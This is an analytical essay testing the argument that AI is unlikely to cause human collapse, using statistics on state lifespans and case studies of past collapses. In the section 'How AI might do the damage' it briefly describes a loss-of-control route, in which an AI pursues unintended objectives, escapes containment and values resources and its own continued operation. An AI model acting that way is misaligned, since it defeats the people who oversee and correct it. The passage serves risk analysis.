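# Base rates, social complexity and defence: is human collapse from AI unlikely?

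## The argument and its terms

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause civilisation to collapse or humans to go extinct. Much of the debate is about how capable AI will become, what goals it will pursue and whether people can keep control of it. Some people argue instead from humanity's record of surviving plagues, world wars, famines and the fall of many empires. They infer that humanity would probably survive AI too.

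In its fullest form the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Shocks have rarely or never ended civilisation (the track-record premise).
2. Social complexity has grown through every shock (the complexity premise).
3. Defence grows along with attack (the defence premise).
4. Modern society and AI are both distributed, so no single failure is fatal (the distribution premise).

Therefore, human collapse from AI is unlikely.

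Social complexity means the number of specialised roles, levels of administration and connections in a society. A country with tax offices, hospitals and a power grid has far more of it than a farming village. The defence premise concerns the offence–defence balance, which is how easily attackers succeed against defenders for a given effort on each side. Defensive scaling is the claim that defensive capability grows at least as fast as offensive capability, so better technology does not shift the balance towards attackers.

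A distributed system spreads its functions over many units, none of them essential to the whole, while a centralised system depends on one unit or a few. Distribution protects against the loss of any one unit. It protects less well against a cascade, in which one part's failure spreads to others that depend on it, or a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a flaw. Ten thousand computers in separate buildings look distributed, but if they all run the same program, one bug can stop them all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) suggest in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if essential institutions come to rely on shared AI models, their failures may be correlated.

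The premises about track record and complexity describe a past trend, which supports a forecast only to the extent that AI resembles earlier shocks. The premises about defence and distribution are meant to supply a mechanism that would keep the trend going even if AI is unlike those shocks. A critic who shows that this mechanism fails for AI can therefore accept every historical fact in the argument and still reject the conclusion.

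### John Smart's version

John M. Smart (2026), a futurist and president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, made nearly all of this argument in an essay for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. He gives no probability of collapse. He aims to advise people on how to live through rapid change, and he thinks the long history of life should be "a source of comfort, not fear".

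In Smart's account of that history, networks have grown more complex for 3.8 billion years. New layers formed on top of old ones: self-replicating chemistry, complex cells, multicellular bodies, nervous systems, human culture and technology, and now self-improving AI. Each layer was orders of magnitude faster and more adaptive than the one before. Smart argues that the older layers survived the arrival of each new one and reorganised their relations with it.

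Smart had discussed shocks at more length in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) and in an exchange with readers beneath that essay, calling catastrophes "catalytic" to network complexity. He wrote that the great extinction events killed most species but removed very little of life's genetic diversity, and that new forms multiplied soon afterwards. He interpreted the fall of Rome in the same way, as the failure of a particular set of organisations while Benedictine monks went on spreading useful techniques, water wheels multiplied across Europe and scientific learning moved to the Middle East. Evo-Devo Universe, a research community that Smart co-founded in 2008, states the general thesis on its website, saying that the growth of complexity since life began has been "curiously smooth" at the level of the network, through catastrophes large and small. The same page adds that many members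 worry about how humanity's adaptiveness could fail.

Smart supports the defence premise with an analogy from immunology. Vast numbers of local cells protect the body, with none in charge. He sees AI "immune systems" emerging in the same way, with many redundant local agents handling cybersecurity and AI systems auditing other AI systems for hidden deception and unsafe behaviour. He also argues from selection that the people and systems around a fragile or rogue AI retire it because it is of no use to them, much as earlier humans domesticated animals by choosing which ones to keep.

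Smart quantifies the distribution premise with his "95/5 Rule", which holds that in any healthy complex system roughly 95% of what happens is local, contingent and unpredictable, and only about 5% is under predictable control from the top. He expects AI to settle into this pattern, and cites estimates that local AI computing is growing faster than centralised AI computing. Large systems run by companies and governments would then face millions of personal AIs that answer to individual users. The personal AIs would push back if a large system overreached, and the large systems would have the computing power to detect and neutralise any personal AI that turned malicious, so neither a dictator nor a rogue algorithm could dominate.

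Smart presents the rule as a result of his own research, but the essay includes no measurements to support it. Even if the ratio is right, it does not show whether the system is fragile. Smart calls the top-down 5% "critical", and a system in which 95% of activity is local can still fail if the other 5% fails. Fragility depends on how much of the system relies on the units at the top, not on how many of them there are.

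There is a larger gap between his premises and the conclusion about humans. Smart calls life's networks immortal, but adds in brackets "not individuals, not species". The qualification is deliberate, since his best evidence is mass extinctions in which the network flourished while most species died. Humans are a species, so if AI replaced humanity and went on building ever more complex systems, Smart's record of growing networks would remain unbroken. In 2021 he wrote that he did not see how biology could remain influential for much longer, at least from a cosmic perspective. His 2026 essay is more reassuring, because in it he predicts a symbiosis in which people and their AIs fuse. But he bases that prediction on his beliefs about AI and how people select it, not on life's 3.8-billion-year record.

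In 2021, one of Smart's readers, who signed as Alex, raised two further objections. Alex granted that ecological webs are usually robust, but said that some have single points of failure, and that losing one pollinator such as the honey bee could ruin much plant life and many human foods. Alex added that recent supply-chain troubles showed how broken networks can set off cascades. Alex also suspected survivorship bias, with adults looking stable because the embryos with serious defects have already died. Smart replied that the stability is real, because the odds of further survival rise as an organism matures. The Evo-Devo Universe page says spontaneous abortions fall from 40% in week 1 of human pregnancy to 0.1% in week 42.

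Smart's comparison of civilisation with embryos is weak, though he has a point about embryos themselves. Doctors can compute a miscarriage rate because they can count the pregnancies that failed, but nobody can count the planets on which a technological civilisation failed. If ours had failed, nobody would be here to note it, so the record we can look back on is biased towards survival, which is known as an observation selection effect. Smart conceded in the 2021 essay that there was "little science today to prove or disprove" his larger beliefs about where networks are heading.

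### A scale of outcomes

"Collapse" can refer to anything from the end of a dynasty to the death of everyone alive, and evidence about one of these may have little bearing on another. Forecasters have had to define their terms precisely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The researchers defined "unrecoverable collapse" as a population below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, continuously for at least a million years. The institute's earlier forecasting tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also used the milder category of "catastrophe" for an event that killed 10% of humanity. Such a loss would be unprecedented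 in modern times, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats it as probably too small to change humanity's course permanently.

| Outcome | What happens | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| State termination | A political unit ends, by conquest, break-up or a change of ruling order | Most of its people may live on under other rulers |
| Collapse | A society rapidly loses a large part of its established social complexity | Survivors in a simpler society, which may recover |
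| Global catastrophe (tournament threshold) | An event kills 10% of humanity | About nine people in ten, with recovery likely |
| Unrecoverable collapse (Forecasting Research Institute threshold) | Population stays under 1 million, or world output under $1 trillion a year, for a million years | Possibly some people, with no recovery |
| Extinction | Every human being dies | Nobody |

Existential catastrophe covers the last two rows of the table, which are extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A disaster that killed 99% of people today would leave around 80 million survivors, and it would not count even if their descendants took ten thousand years to get back above both lines. Sienicki and Sienicki use a broader category that includes permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it. That outcome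 doesn't fit neatly into any row, because people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout.

The four-premise argument is strongest near the bottom of the scale. People live in many places under many conditions, and the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 project stressed that killing everyone is hard even for something able to kill a great many. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, accept that anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The argument has less support higher up the scale, because the fact that humans have never died out is no evidence that a particular government or electricity grid will last.

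### Base rates and reference classes

An argument from the past can use a base rate to turn history into a probability. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a class of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Scott Alexander gives an example in *The Extinction Tournament*, a July 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Several centuries of records on natural plagues give a base rate of about 25% per century for a plague of the relevant size. From this he estimated about a 20% chance of such a plague between 2023 and 2100.

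Converting a 25% chance of a great plague per century into a chance by 2100 uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that something which has lasted until now ends in the next year. Here, that something is a run of years without a great plague. If the hazard rate $h$ is the same every year, the probability of a century without a great plague is $(1-h)^{100}$. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives $h \approx 0.0029$, or about 0.29% a year. The chance of at least one great plague in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 is then $1-(1-h)^{77} \approx 0.20$.

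The arithmetic is easy, but the assumptions are open to dispute. Alexander pointed out that medicine is now better than in most of the centuries on record. If better medicine has halved the yearly hazard, the chance by 2100 drops to roughly 10%. Using only the decades since antibiotics, which resemble the present more closely, leaves too few cases for a good estimate. Every base rate involves this trade-off between the number of cases and their relevance.

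The choice of reference class is even harder for AI, and it can decide the answer before any evidence is considered. Endings are common among past states, but there have been no human extinctions in all the years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Another possible class is species that met a more intelligent competitor. The worried participants in the 2023 project started there, citing the large mammals that vanished from most continents after humans arrived, while the sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly. A constant hazard rate is also a strong assumption here, because people who fear AI claim that it will raise the hazard. An average over earlier centuries cannot by itself refute that claim.

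### How AI might do the damage

People who expect great harm from AI describe three main routes. In misuse, people deliberately use a system to cause destruction, and the system may work exactly as its makers intended. In loss of control, an AI system pursues objectives that differ from what its designers wanted, and the people responsible fail to contain or stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that such a system need not be conscious or hostile, since resources and continued operation can be useful for almost any objective. In the third route, gradual loss of human influence, institutions hand one decision after another to AI until people can no longer take the decisions back. This may involve no attacker and no sudden shock, so records of how societies survived attacks and shocks offer little guidance on it. None of the three routes leads automatically to an existential catastrophe. Sienicki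 and Sienicki insist that each step from a first failure to a permanent outcome needs its own evidence, and that many published scenarios assume capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

The lifespans of past states and the long survival of the human species both bear on the track-record premise. They concern opposite ends of the scale of outcomes, from the end of a single state to human extinction, and the survival record is subject to the observation selection effect. Case studies of collapse test the complexity premise. If a society lost writing, towns or long-distance trade for centuries, complexity did not grow through that shock in that place, even if it grew elsewhere in the network.

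Mathematical models can show under what conditions defence keeps pace with attack as both sides invest more. The history of war and disease shows how often those conditions held. Software security tests the defence premise more directly, because attackers and defenders there already use AI. For the distribution premise, network theory identifies which patterns of connection survive the loss of units and which spread failures. Records of real breakdowns show whether systems that looked distributed in fact depended on a central part or shared a flaw. Scenario studies and forecasts address the conclusion directly rather than the premises. The studies examine what AI would have to do to cause a collapse, and the forecasts record how likely informed people think that is.

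## How long past states lasted

Hundreds of states have ended in recorded history, enough for researchers to study their lifespans with the statistics actuaries use for people. The results bear on the track-record premise. Researchers agree that states often end, but disagree about whether an old state is in more danger than a young one. Much of that disagreement depends on how many short-lived states are missing from the data.

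### Survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. It uses two functions. The survival function $S(t)$ is the share of cases that are still going at age $t$. The other is the hazard rate, written $h(t)$ because it can change with age, although in the plague example it was the same every year. Either function can be worked out from the other, because

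$$S(t)=\exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right).$$

A common way to estimate $S(t)$ from data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) applied to the lifetimes of 100,000 simulated political regimes:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{i:\,t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of cases that end at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that had lasted until then. Suppose 5 of 100 states end at age 10, and 19 of the remaining 95 end at age 50. The estimate drops to 0.95 at age 10 and to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 at age 50. The calculation can also include states that still exist, which statisticians call censored cases. They count towards $n_i$ up to their present age and then drop out.

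The simplest model has a constant hazard $\lambda$, which gives an exponential survival function, $e^{-\lambda t}$, and a mean lifespan of $1/\lambda$. This model is memoryless, meaning that the chance of ending next year does not depend on how long something has already lasted. Human lives don't fit it, because a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's release on a 2023 study of states. The reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE were memoryless, ending at a constant rate with a half-life of 10 years, according to work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg that Haywood describes in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*.

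If states last 200 years on average and face a constant hazard, the hazard rate is 1/200, or 0.5% a year, and a state's chance of ending within a century is $1-e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%. Half of such states end within 139 years, which is less than the mean because a few very long-lived states pull the mean up. About 8% last 500 years. Because the hazard is constant, a state that has already lasted 300 years has the same 39% chance of ending in the next hundred.

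### Does the risk rise with age?

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found this memoryless pattern in real empires. He used dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for about 40 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifespans fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years, so an empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted 20. Arbesman compared the result with the lifespans of biological species and of firms.

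Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years, with a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have a median of 207 and a standard deviation of 298. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and a theoretical curve, found no significant departure from the exponential (p = 0.71). Ciliberti adds that a high p-value does not prove the model right. The test was also lenient, because he set the curve's mean from the same data.

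A third study found that the lifespans of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912 CE followed a power law, according to collapse researcher Luke Kemp's chapter *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). The study suggested self-organised criticality as the explanation, meaning that a system drifts by itself into a state where a small disturbance can set off a failure of any size. If the share of dynasties surviving to age $t$ falls as a power of age, $S(t)\propto t^{-k}$, the hazard, or yearly risk of ending, is $k/t$, so a dynasty aged 200 faces half the risk of one aged 100. Older states would then be safer, but 22 cases are very few for distinguishing a power law from other curves. A power law also has no maximum age, which is hard to reconcile with the upper limit of about 300 years for Chinese dynasties in the Washington State University release.

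The largest of these studies contradicts all three. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues analysed two collections of premodern states. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), one contained 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800, taken from MOROS, and the other contained 291 polities from Seshat, a databank on past societies that historians and archaeologists maintain. Scheffer and colleagues fitted several survival models to each collection. The best was a "saturating risk" model, in which few young states end, the risk of ending climbs steeply for about two centuries and then stays roughly level. Because the risk levels off, some states can last for millennia, which would be nearly impossible if it kept doubling as a person's risk of death does.

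The effect of a rising hazard is easiest to see with the mean held at about 200 years. Suppose the hazard starts at zero, rises in a straight line to 0.9% a year at age 200 and stays there. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the fitted values.) The chance of ending within the next century is then:

| Age of the state now | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Newly founded | 39% | 20% |
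| 100 years | 39% | 49% |
| 200 years or more | 39% | 59% |

The same average lifespan gives an old state a much worse outlook under the rising-hazard model. The United States, which turned 250 in 2026, would belong in the bottom row if the pattern held for modern states. Scheffer told the Wageningen magazine Resource that it is unclear whether it does, and that modern technology and international economic cooperation may have a stabilising effect (*Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023). But in the University of Exeter release, he said we cannot expect modern societies to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones.

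### The missing young states

The rising hazard may come from the way historians collect data. A state that fell after fifteen years may have left no inscriptions or coins, and historians may classify it as a revolt instead of a state. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand 2024) gives the republican Commonwealth of England, which lasted eleven years, as an example of a state that can be missing from the data. Researchers also sampled most of the Seshat data at 100-year intervals, so a state that didn't span the turn of a century was included only if someone deliberately added it.

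Wand built a model in which age makes no difference to a state's risk but does affect its chance of getting into the database. True lifespans follow $e^{-\lambda_s t}$, and a state that lasted $t$ years has a probability $1-e^{-\lambda_p t}$ of being on record. The lifespans that researchers observe are then proportional to the product:

$$f(t)\propto e^{-\lambda_s t}-e^{-(\lambda_s+\lambda_p)t}.$$

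This curve starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, much like the histograms of MOROS and Seshat. Wand compared it with the saturating-risk model using the Akaike information criterion, which scores how well a model fits, with a penalty for each parameter. The saturating-risk model scored better by about 1.1 points on MOROS, which is negligible, and by slightly more on Seshat. Wand doesn't claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, and notes that they had acknowledged a bias against poorly documented areas.

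Wand's explanation needs a great many missing states. NZCity reports that Kemp's team more recently put the mean lifespan of a state at 326 years. If the true mean were 200 years and missing records accounted for the whole difference, Wand's formula would imply that a state that lasted a century had only about a one-in-four chance of being in the database. That is believable for the third millennium BCE, but much less so for medieval Europe or China. Missing data could plausibly account for part of the rise, but finding out how much would require fitting the model separately to well-documented regions.

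Some other evidence supports Wand. Ciliberti's list includes several empires that lasted only a few years, among them the Third Reich and Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom, and his data show no sign that empires were safer when young. In modern Africa, where short-lived governments are well recorded, *Cliophysics* found that many countries had a U-shaped failure rate, high at the start, lower in the middle and rising later. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* found that the longer a state had existed, the lower its risk of destabilisation. However, neither of these last two papers measured the end of states, which usually survive a change of regime or a wave of unrest.

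A newer dataset has the same problem. In *Cliopatria*, Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025) mapped more than 1,600 political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024 CE, several times as many as in MOROS. They took the borders from 508 hand-drawn maps, each for a single year, with gaps of centuries between the earliest ones. With rare exceptions, they left out entities that covered less than 5,000 square kilometres or lasted less than 50 years. An analyst who overlooked this would find almost no states ending before age 50 and wrongly conclude that young states are safe. Studying survival only from age 50 onward would avoid this error, but the analyst would then learn nothing about the early decades, where Scheffer and Wand differ most.

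### Why states might age

If the risk does rise, something must weaken states over a couple of centuries. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing inequality, institutions that extract wealth for an elite, and increasing complexity. They also looked for "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from each disturbance. According to Resilience, the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the last. Scheffer concedes that such examples are not irrefutable evidence, because most premodern states left no data of this kind.

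Growing complexity is the suggestion that matters most here, since the complexity premise treats it as a sign of strength. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turned the idea into an equation for an empire's territory $x$:

$$\dot x = r x\,(1-e^{\alpha t}).$$

Time is measured from the empire's peak, at $t=0$. Before the peak, the bracket is positive and the empire expands at a rate that depends on $r$. Afterwards, the exponential term, which represents the growing burden of administration and coordination, outweighs the gains and territory shrinks. The curve fitted the recorded areas of fourteen empires, including the British, the Mongol and the Napoleonic. For Britain, the fitted $\alpha$ was about 7% a year, and the overseas Colonial Service grew by roughly 5–7% a year, from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000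 posts in 1954.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Every curve with a positive $\alpha$ rises and then falls, and all fourteen empires were already known to have done so, so the exercise could not have shown that some empires avoid decline. Roman and colleagues also smoothed the data and removed some abrupt drops as likely artefacts of reporting, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did break away in those years. Ciliberti, who kept the sudden endings, found that empires lasting less than three centuries usually ended at or near their greatest size, and that only longer-lived ones shrank noticeably first.

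### What counts as an end in MOROS

The meaning of a state's lifespan depends on which events count as its end. MOROS (Mortality of States) lists more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a group of central institutions that govern the people of a bounded territory and use coercion to take resources from them. To qualify, a polity needed a formal apparatus for imposing rules, authority that did not rest on one ruler's charisma, and continuous rule over more than one city. Kemp also considered how far experts agreed about each case.

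An entry's end date marks a significant change in the state's form, function or sovereignty. Such changes include the destruction of a society's institutions, but also Rome's change from republic to empire and the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another after a coup. The dates follow specialists' conventions, which often do not define an end. Some dates stand for processes that took decades. Constantinople fell to Crusaders in 1204 and to the Ottomans in 1453, so the Byzantine Empire has two defensible end dates. Where sources disagree, Kemp records the lowest and highest credible estimates.

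Kemp also left out 30 polities, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui, because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear that they were states. The dataset also excludes city-states and societies without a state. People often cite it in discussions of collapse, but it omits several of the most famous collapses and includes many palace coups.

MOROS has several versions, according to its page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). A "maximalist" version uses the conventional dates. A "minimalist" version counts an end only when a state lost its independence for more than 25 years, which excludes many changes of ruler. A third covers the 59 "mega-empires" that exceeded a million square kilometres. Kemp advises researchers to run their analyses on all the versions.

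Seshat uses a broader unit, the polity. *Rise of the war machines* defines this as any independent political unit, from a self-governing village to an empire, and explains that the sample comes from fixed areas of about 100 by 100 kilometres around the world. Ciliberti's source treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire lasting more than a thousand years but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. These choices help explain why published mean lifespans range from about 200 to 326 years, and there is no single correct figure.

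### Two ways to misread the figures

These lifespans are those of states, but people who think civilisation is fragile sometimes read them as showing the rate at which civilisations end. The Resource headline uses "civilisations" where the study had states. Sivadas's draft on existential threats, *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, starts from the claim that the longevity of historical civilisations follows an exponential distribution, and cites Arbesman, who studied empires. On this reading, civilisation would have a 39% chance of ending in any century. By the same reasoning, Chinese civilisation would have ended with each of 22 dynasties, although people went on farming, trading and writing Chinese after every one. CSER warns users of MOROS against this confusion. Estimating a rate of collapse would require data that separate the loss of a society's complexity from a change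 of government, and Kemp names that separation as one of the main improvements still to make.

Hundreds of states have ended without human extinction. People who think civilisation is safe may make the opposite mistake of concluding from this that the end of a state, or whatever causes it, cannot lead to extinction. If an event has not happened in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability per trial is roughly $3/n$. With the 324 states in Scheffer's sample, that limit is about a 0.9% chance of extinction per ending.

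Even this modest limit assumes that each ending was a trial in which extinction could have occurred, but hardly any were. *The vulnerability of aging states* lists conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts as immediate causes of termination. A coup in one kingdom could not kill people on other continents, and in a conquest one state ended because another succeeded. These endings are good evidence for the undisputed point that coups and conquests do not exterminate humanity. They provide very little evidence about a cause that could reach everyone at once, as people who fear AI think it might. The lack of any recorded extinction is also subject to the observation selection effect.

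The figures bear fairly directly on plans to control AI, which often rely on particular governments to enforce rules for decades. A state with a 0.5% chance of ending each year has about a 14% chance of ending within 30 years, and at 0.9% a year the chance is about 24%. Many of those endings would be regime changes that spared the population, but a new regime might not keep the old one's rules. As Scheffer said, it is unclear whether premodern rates apply to modern states.

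### Are states still independent trials?

The limit of $3/n$ also assumes that one ending has no influence on the next, which was never quite true. Kemp uses 1177 BCE as a rough date for the collapse of a network of Bronze Age states. In the Cliopatria maps, the number of polities drops when an empire swallows its neighbours and jumps when it breaks up, so a single event can end many states or create many. The computer model in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* includes such links between states. About 30% of its simulated states collapsed from internal pressures of population and competition among elites, and growing states annexed the rest. Its very largest empires all collapsed from within, because they had few rivals strong enough to invade them.

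Such links reduce the evidence in the record. If the 324 endings amounted to only 60 independent episodes, the upper limit would rise from 0.9% per ending to about 5% per episode. For most of history, though, distance kept the links regional, so the fall of a Chinese dynasty could not bring down a kingdom in the Andes.

Modern states share financial markets, supply chains and, increasingly, software. In a passage quoted by Resilience, Kemp and his colleagues argue that instability in a superpower such as the United States could set off a domino effect, and that interconnection amplified the shocks of Covid-19 and the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The same connections can bring help from outside, which is part of why Scheffer called economic cooperation stabilising. On either view, today's roughly 200 states are no longer independent cases. If they survive or collapse together, the relevant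 sample is one global system, and that single case is censored, meaning that it has not yet ended. Counting from 1945, it has lasted about 80 years. The 95% upper limit on its yearly hazard is then 3/80, or nearly 4%, which is compatible with anything from near-certain survival to near-certain failure over the next century.

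## What past collapses did to people and to social complexity

A state's end date shows when its rulers lost power, but not whether their subjects starved, moved away or carried on farming under new rulers. Historians have to work that out from village sites, bones, pollen and tax records. Four disasters for which the evidence is unusually good provide a hard test of the complexity premise: the fall of the Western Roman Empire, the abandonment of the Maya cities, the Black Death and the European conquest of the Americas.

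### The Western Roman Empire

All population figures for the fall of Rome are estimates. In *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), McEvedy and Jones estimate that Europe's population fell by 28%, from 36 million in 200 CE to 26 million in 600. Parts of the West lost far more. Devereaux (2022) writes in the essay *Rome* that the city of Rome shrank from a million people to 80,000. The people of Arles moved inside their amphitheatre and used its outer wall as their city wall.

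The countryside lost people too, so these city-dwellers had not simply moved there. In a later part of *Rome* (2022), Devereaux reviews field surveys, in which archaeologists search large areas for datable pottery and other remains. The number of rural sites fell across most of the West, often by half or more, and by three-quarters in one survey near Rome. The true loss was probably smaller, because people after Rome built in wood and owned fewer pots, which makes their villages easier for archaeologists to miss.

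The West also lost most of its institutions. Fourth-century emperors had a professional army of about 400,000 and a bureaucracy of about 35,000. The kings who took over in Gaul, Spain and Italy tried to keep the system going, but according to Devereaux they were short of literate officials, and the cities through which Rome had governed were shrinking. Major Frankish armies were at most half the size of late Roman field armies and mostly amateur. Western church buildings did not match late Roman ones in size until the ninth century. But the Church thrived as an organisation, and the eastern half of the empire lasted another thousand years.

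Ordinary people became poorer as well. According to *Rome*, the average cow stood 120 cm tall under the Romans and 112 cm in the early Middle Ages, shorter than before the Romans came. Devereaux argues that Roman peace and a common currency had let regions specialise, as southern Spain did in olive oil. When long-distance trade broke down, farmers had to grow a bit of everything and produced less, so the same land supported fewer people. Some historians describe the period as a gradual transformation, but Ward-Perkins, in *The End of The Roman Empire*, rejects this view on archaeological grounds. The two sides are partly talking about different things, since language and religion outlasted trade and town life.

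Devereaux reproduces Bruce Frier's estimates of when each region returned to its Roman-era population level. The Danube provinces recovered in about 1100, Gaul and Spain in about 1200, and Italy in about 1250, six to eight centuries after the last western emperor lost his throne in 476. The people who rebuilt were mostly descendants of the old provincials, because there had been few invaders.

### The Classic Maya lowlands

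In the eighth century CE, the lowlands of what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico held dozens of rival Maya cities, each ruled by a king who claimed divine authority. In *Ancient lowland Maya complexity as revealed by airborne laser scanning of northern Guatemala*, Canuto, Estrada-Belli and colleagues (2018) mapped buildings hidden under the forest and extrapolated from them to estimate that 7 to 11 million people lived in the central lowlands.

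Between about 750 and 950, people left most of the southern cities. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) used an older estimate that the southern population fell by 85%, from about 3 million to 450,000, in roughly 75 years. Archaeologists now think the decline was slower and varied from city to city. Estimates of the population loss in the worst-hit areas reach 90%, but this includes people who moved to the coasts and to the north, where Chichén Itzá grew as the southern cities emptied.

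The southern Maya lowlands lost their royal courts and the work those courts commissioned. The last known monument with a full date in the Maya Long Count calendar, at Toniná, is from 909. Elsewhere, Maya scribes kept writing books until the Spanish conquest, and an independent Maya kingdom survived in the Guatemalan forest until 1697. Several million people speak Mayan languages today.

The abandoned heartland never recovered in its old form. The Petén, once among its most crowded parts, had only about 25,000 inhabitants in the early 1960s. Most of the settlers who repopulated it after that came from elsewhere in Guatemala. Social complexity did not return there for a thousand years, although people with the same crops and, for much of that time, the same writing lived a few hundred kilometres away.

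### The Black Death

Plague reached Europe in 1347. Devereaux says it killed about a third of the population, while the historian Ole Benedictow, in *The Black Death 1346–1353* (2004), argued for about 60%. For England, whose records are among the best, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues estimate in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015) that the population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351. The losses were uneven, and pollen in lake sediments shows that farming continued or even expanded in some parts of Europe.

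Hardly any European institution disappeared after the Black Death. England and France went back to fighting the Hundred Years War, and the courts, universities and Church continued. Serfdom was the main exception, at least in western Europe, because labourers had become scarce and could bargain. Survivors gave up the worst land and farmed the best, so each of them produced more and lived better. Their descendants restored Europe's earlier population during the sixteenth century, though England, where plague kept returning, took until the seventeenth.

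Egypt fared worse. Plague there coincided with floods that ruined crops and with wars in Asia that disrupted trade. Famine followed, and eventually a revolt in which rebels killed the sultan (Hoyer 2024, *History's crisis detectives*).

Western Europe may have lost a larger share of its people to plague than to the fall of Rome, yet it recovered several centuries sooner. Survivors of the fourteenth-century plague still had markets, courts and a currency, which had failed when Rome fell in the fifth century. A society's prospects after a disaster therefore depend heavily on whether its institutions survive, as well as on how many people die.

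### The Americas after 1492

Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from about 8 million to over 100 million. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined regional figures in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* and arrived at about 60 million, with a middle range of 45 to 78 million. They estimate that about 90% had died within roughly a century. Most died from smallpox, measles and other Eurasian diseases, and the rest from war, enslavement, forced labour and hunger.

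The states fell faster than their populations declined. Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with a small Spanish force and a far larger army of Indigenous allies, after smallpox had spread through the city. In 1532 Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler, just after a civil war. The conquerors then replaced the state religions and ruling elites, and burned so many Maya books that only four are known to survive.

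The population of the Americas returned to about 60 million by around 1850, but most of these people descended wholly or partly from Europeans and Africans. Indigenous peoples survived but did not regain their states. The World Bank counted about 42 million Indigenous people in Latin America in 2010.

The conquest of the Aztec and Inca states is the most relevant of the four cases to AI, because a newcomer with unfamiliar capabilities ended whole civilisations. Both states had been expanding, and nothing in their own history would have led them to expect this. World population kept growing, but humanity survived because the conquerors were also human, so its survival doesn't show that the conquered societies were robust. If the newcomer were an AI system, its success would not guarantee that any people survived.

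The comparison has limits. Disease did most of the damage, and it did so only because the populations of the two hemispheres had been separated for more than ten thousand years. By contrast, developers build AI within human society, and it runs on power stations and chips that people make and maintain. Cortés also needed local allies, and people could refuse to ally with AI. But the Indigenous groups who helped him had good reasons to, and they could not foresee what would follow.

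### Measuring whether complexity keeps growing

Four cases are too few to establish a trend. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) looked for one in the Seshat databank in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They studied 414 polities in 30 of its small regions, three in each of ten parts of the world, from as early as 9600 BCE to as late as 1900 CE.

For each polity they recorded 51 variables and combined these into nine scores:

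- the population of the polity, its territory and the size of its largest city
- the number of levels of hierarchy, and the presence of specialised officials such as judges
- infrastructure, writing, the range of texts and the type of money

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between societies. The best combination captured 77% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the nine scores had been unrelated, and all nine contributed about equally. Large polities also tended to have officials, writing and money, so a single number from 0 to 10 could represent a society's complexity.

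Over ten thousand years that number generally rose, though it often stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. It also fell at some point in most regions, sometimes dramatically. Turchin and colleagues call the rise "ratchet-like", because a society that shrinks can keep its writing, coins or roads and use them to grow again. After Rome fell, for example, Italy still had writing, texts and coins. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, used an improved version of the data on 271 societies and found two clearly separate types. This result fits a history of jumps better than the "curiously smooth" growth that Evo-Devo Universe describes.

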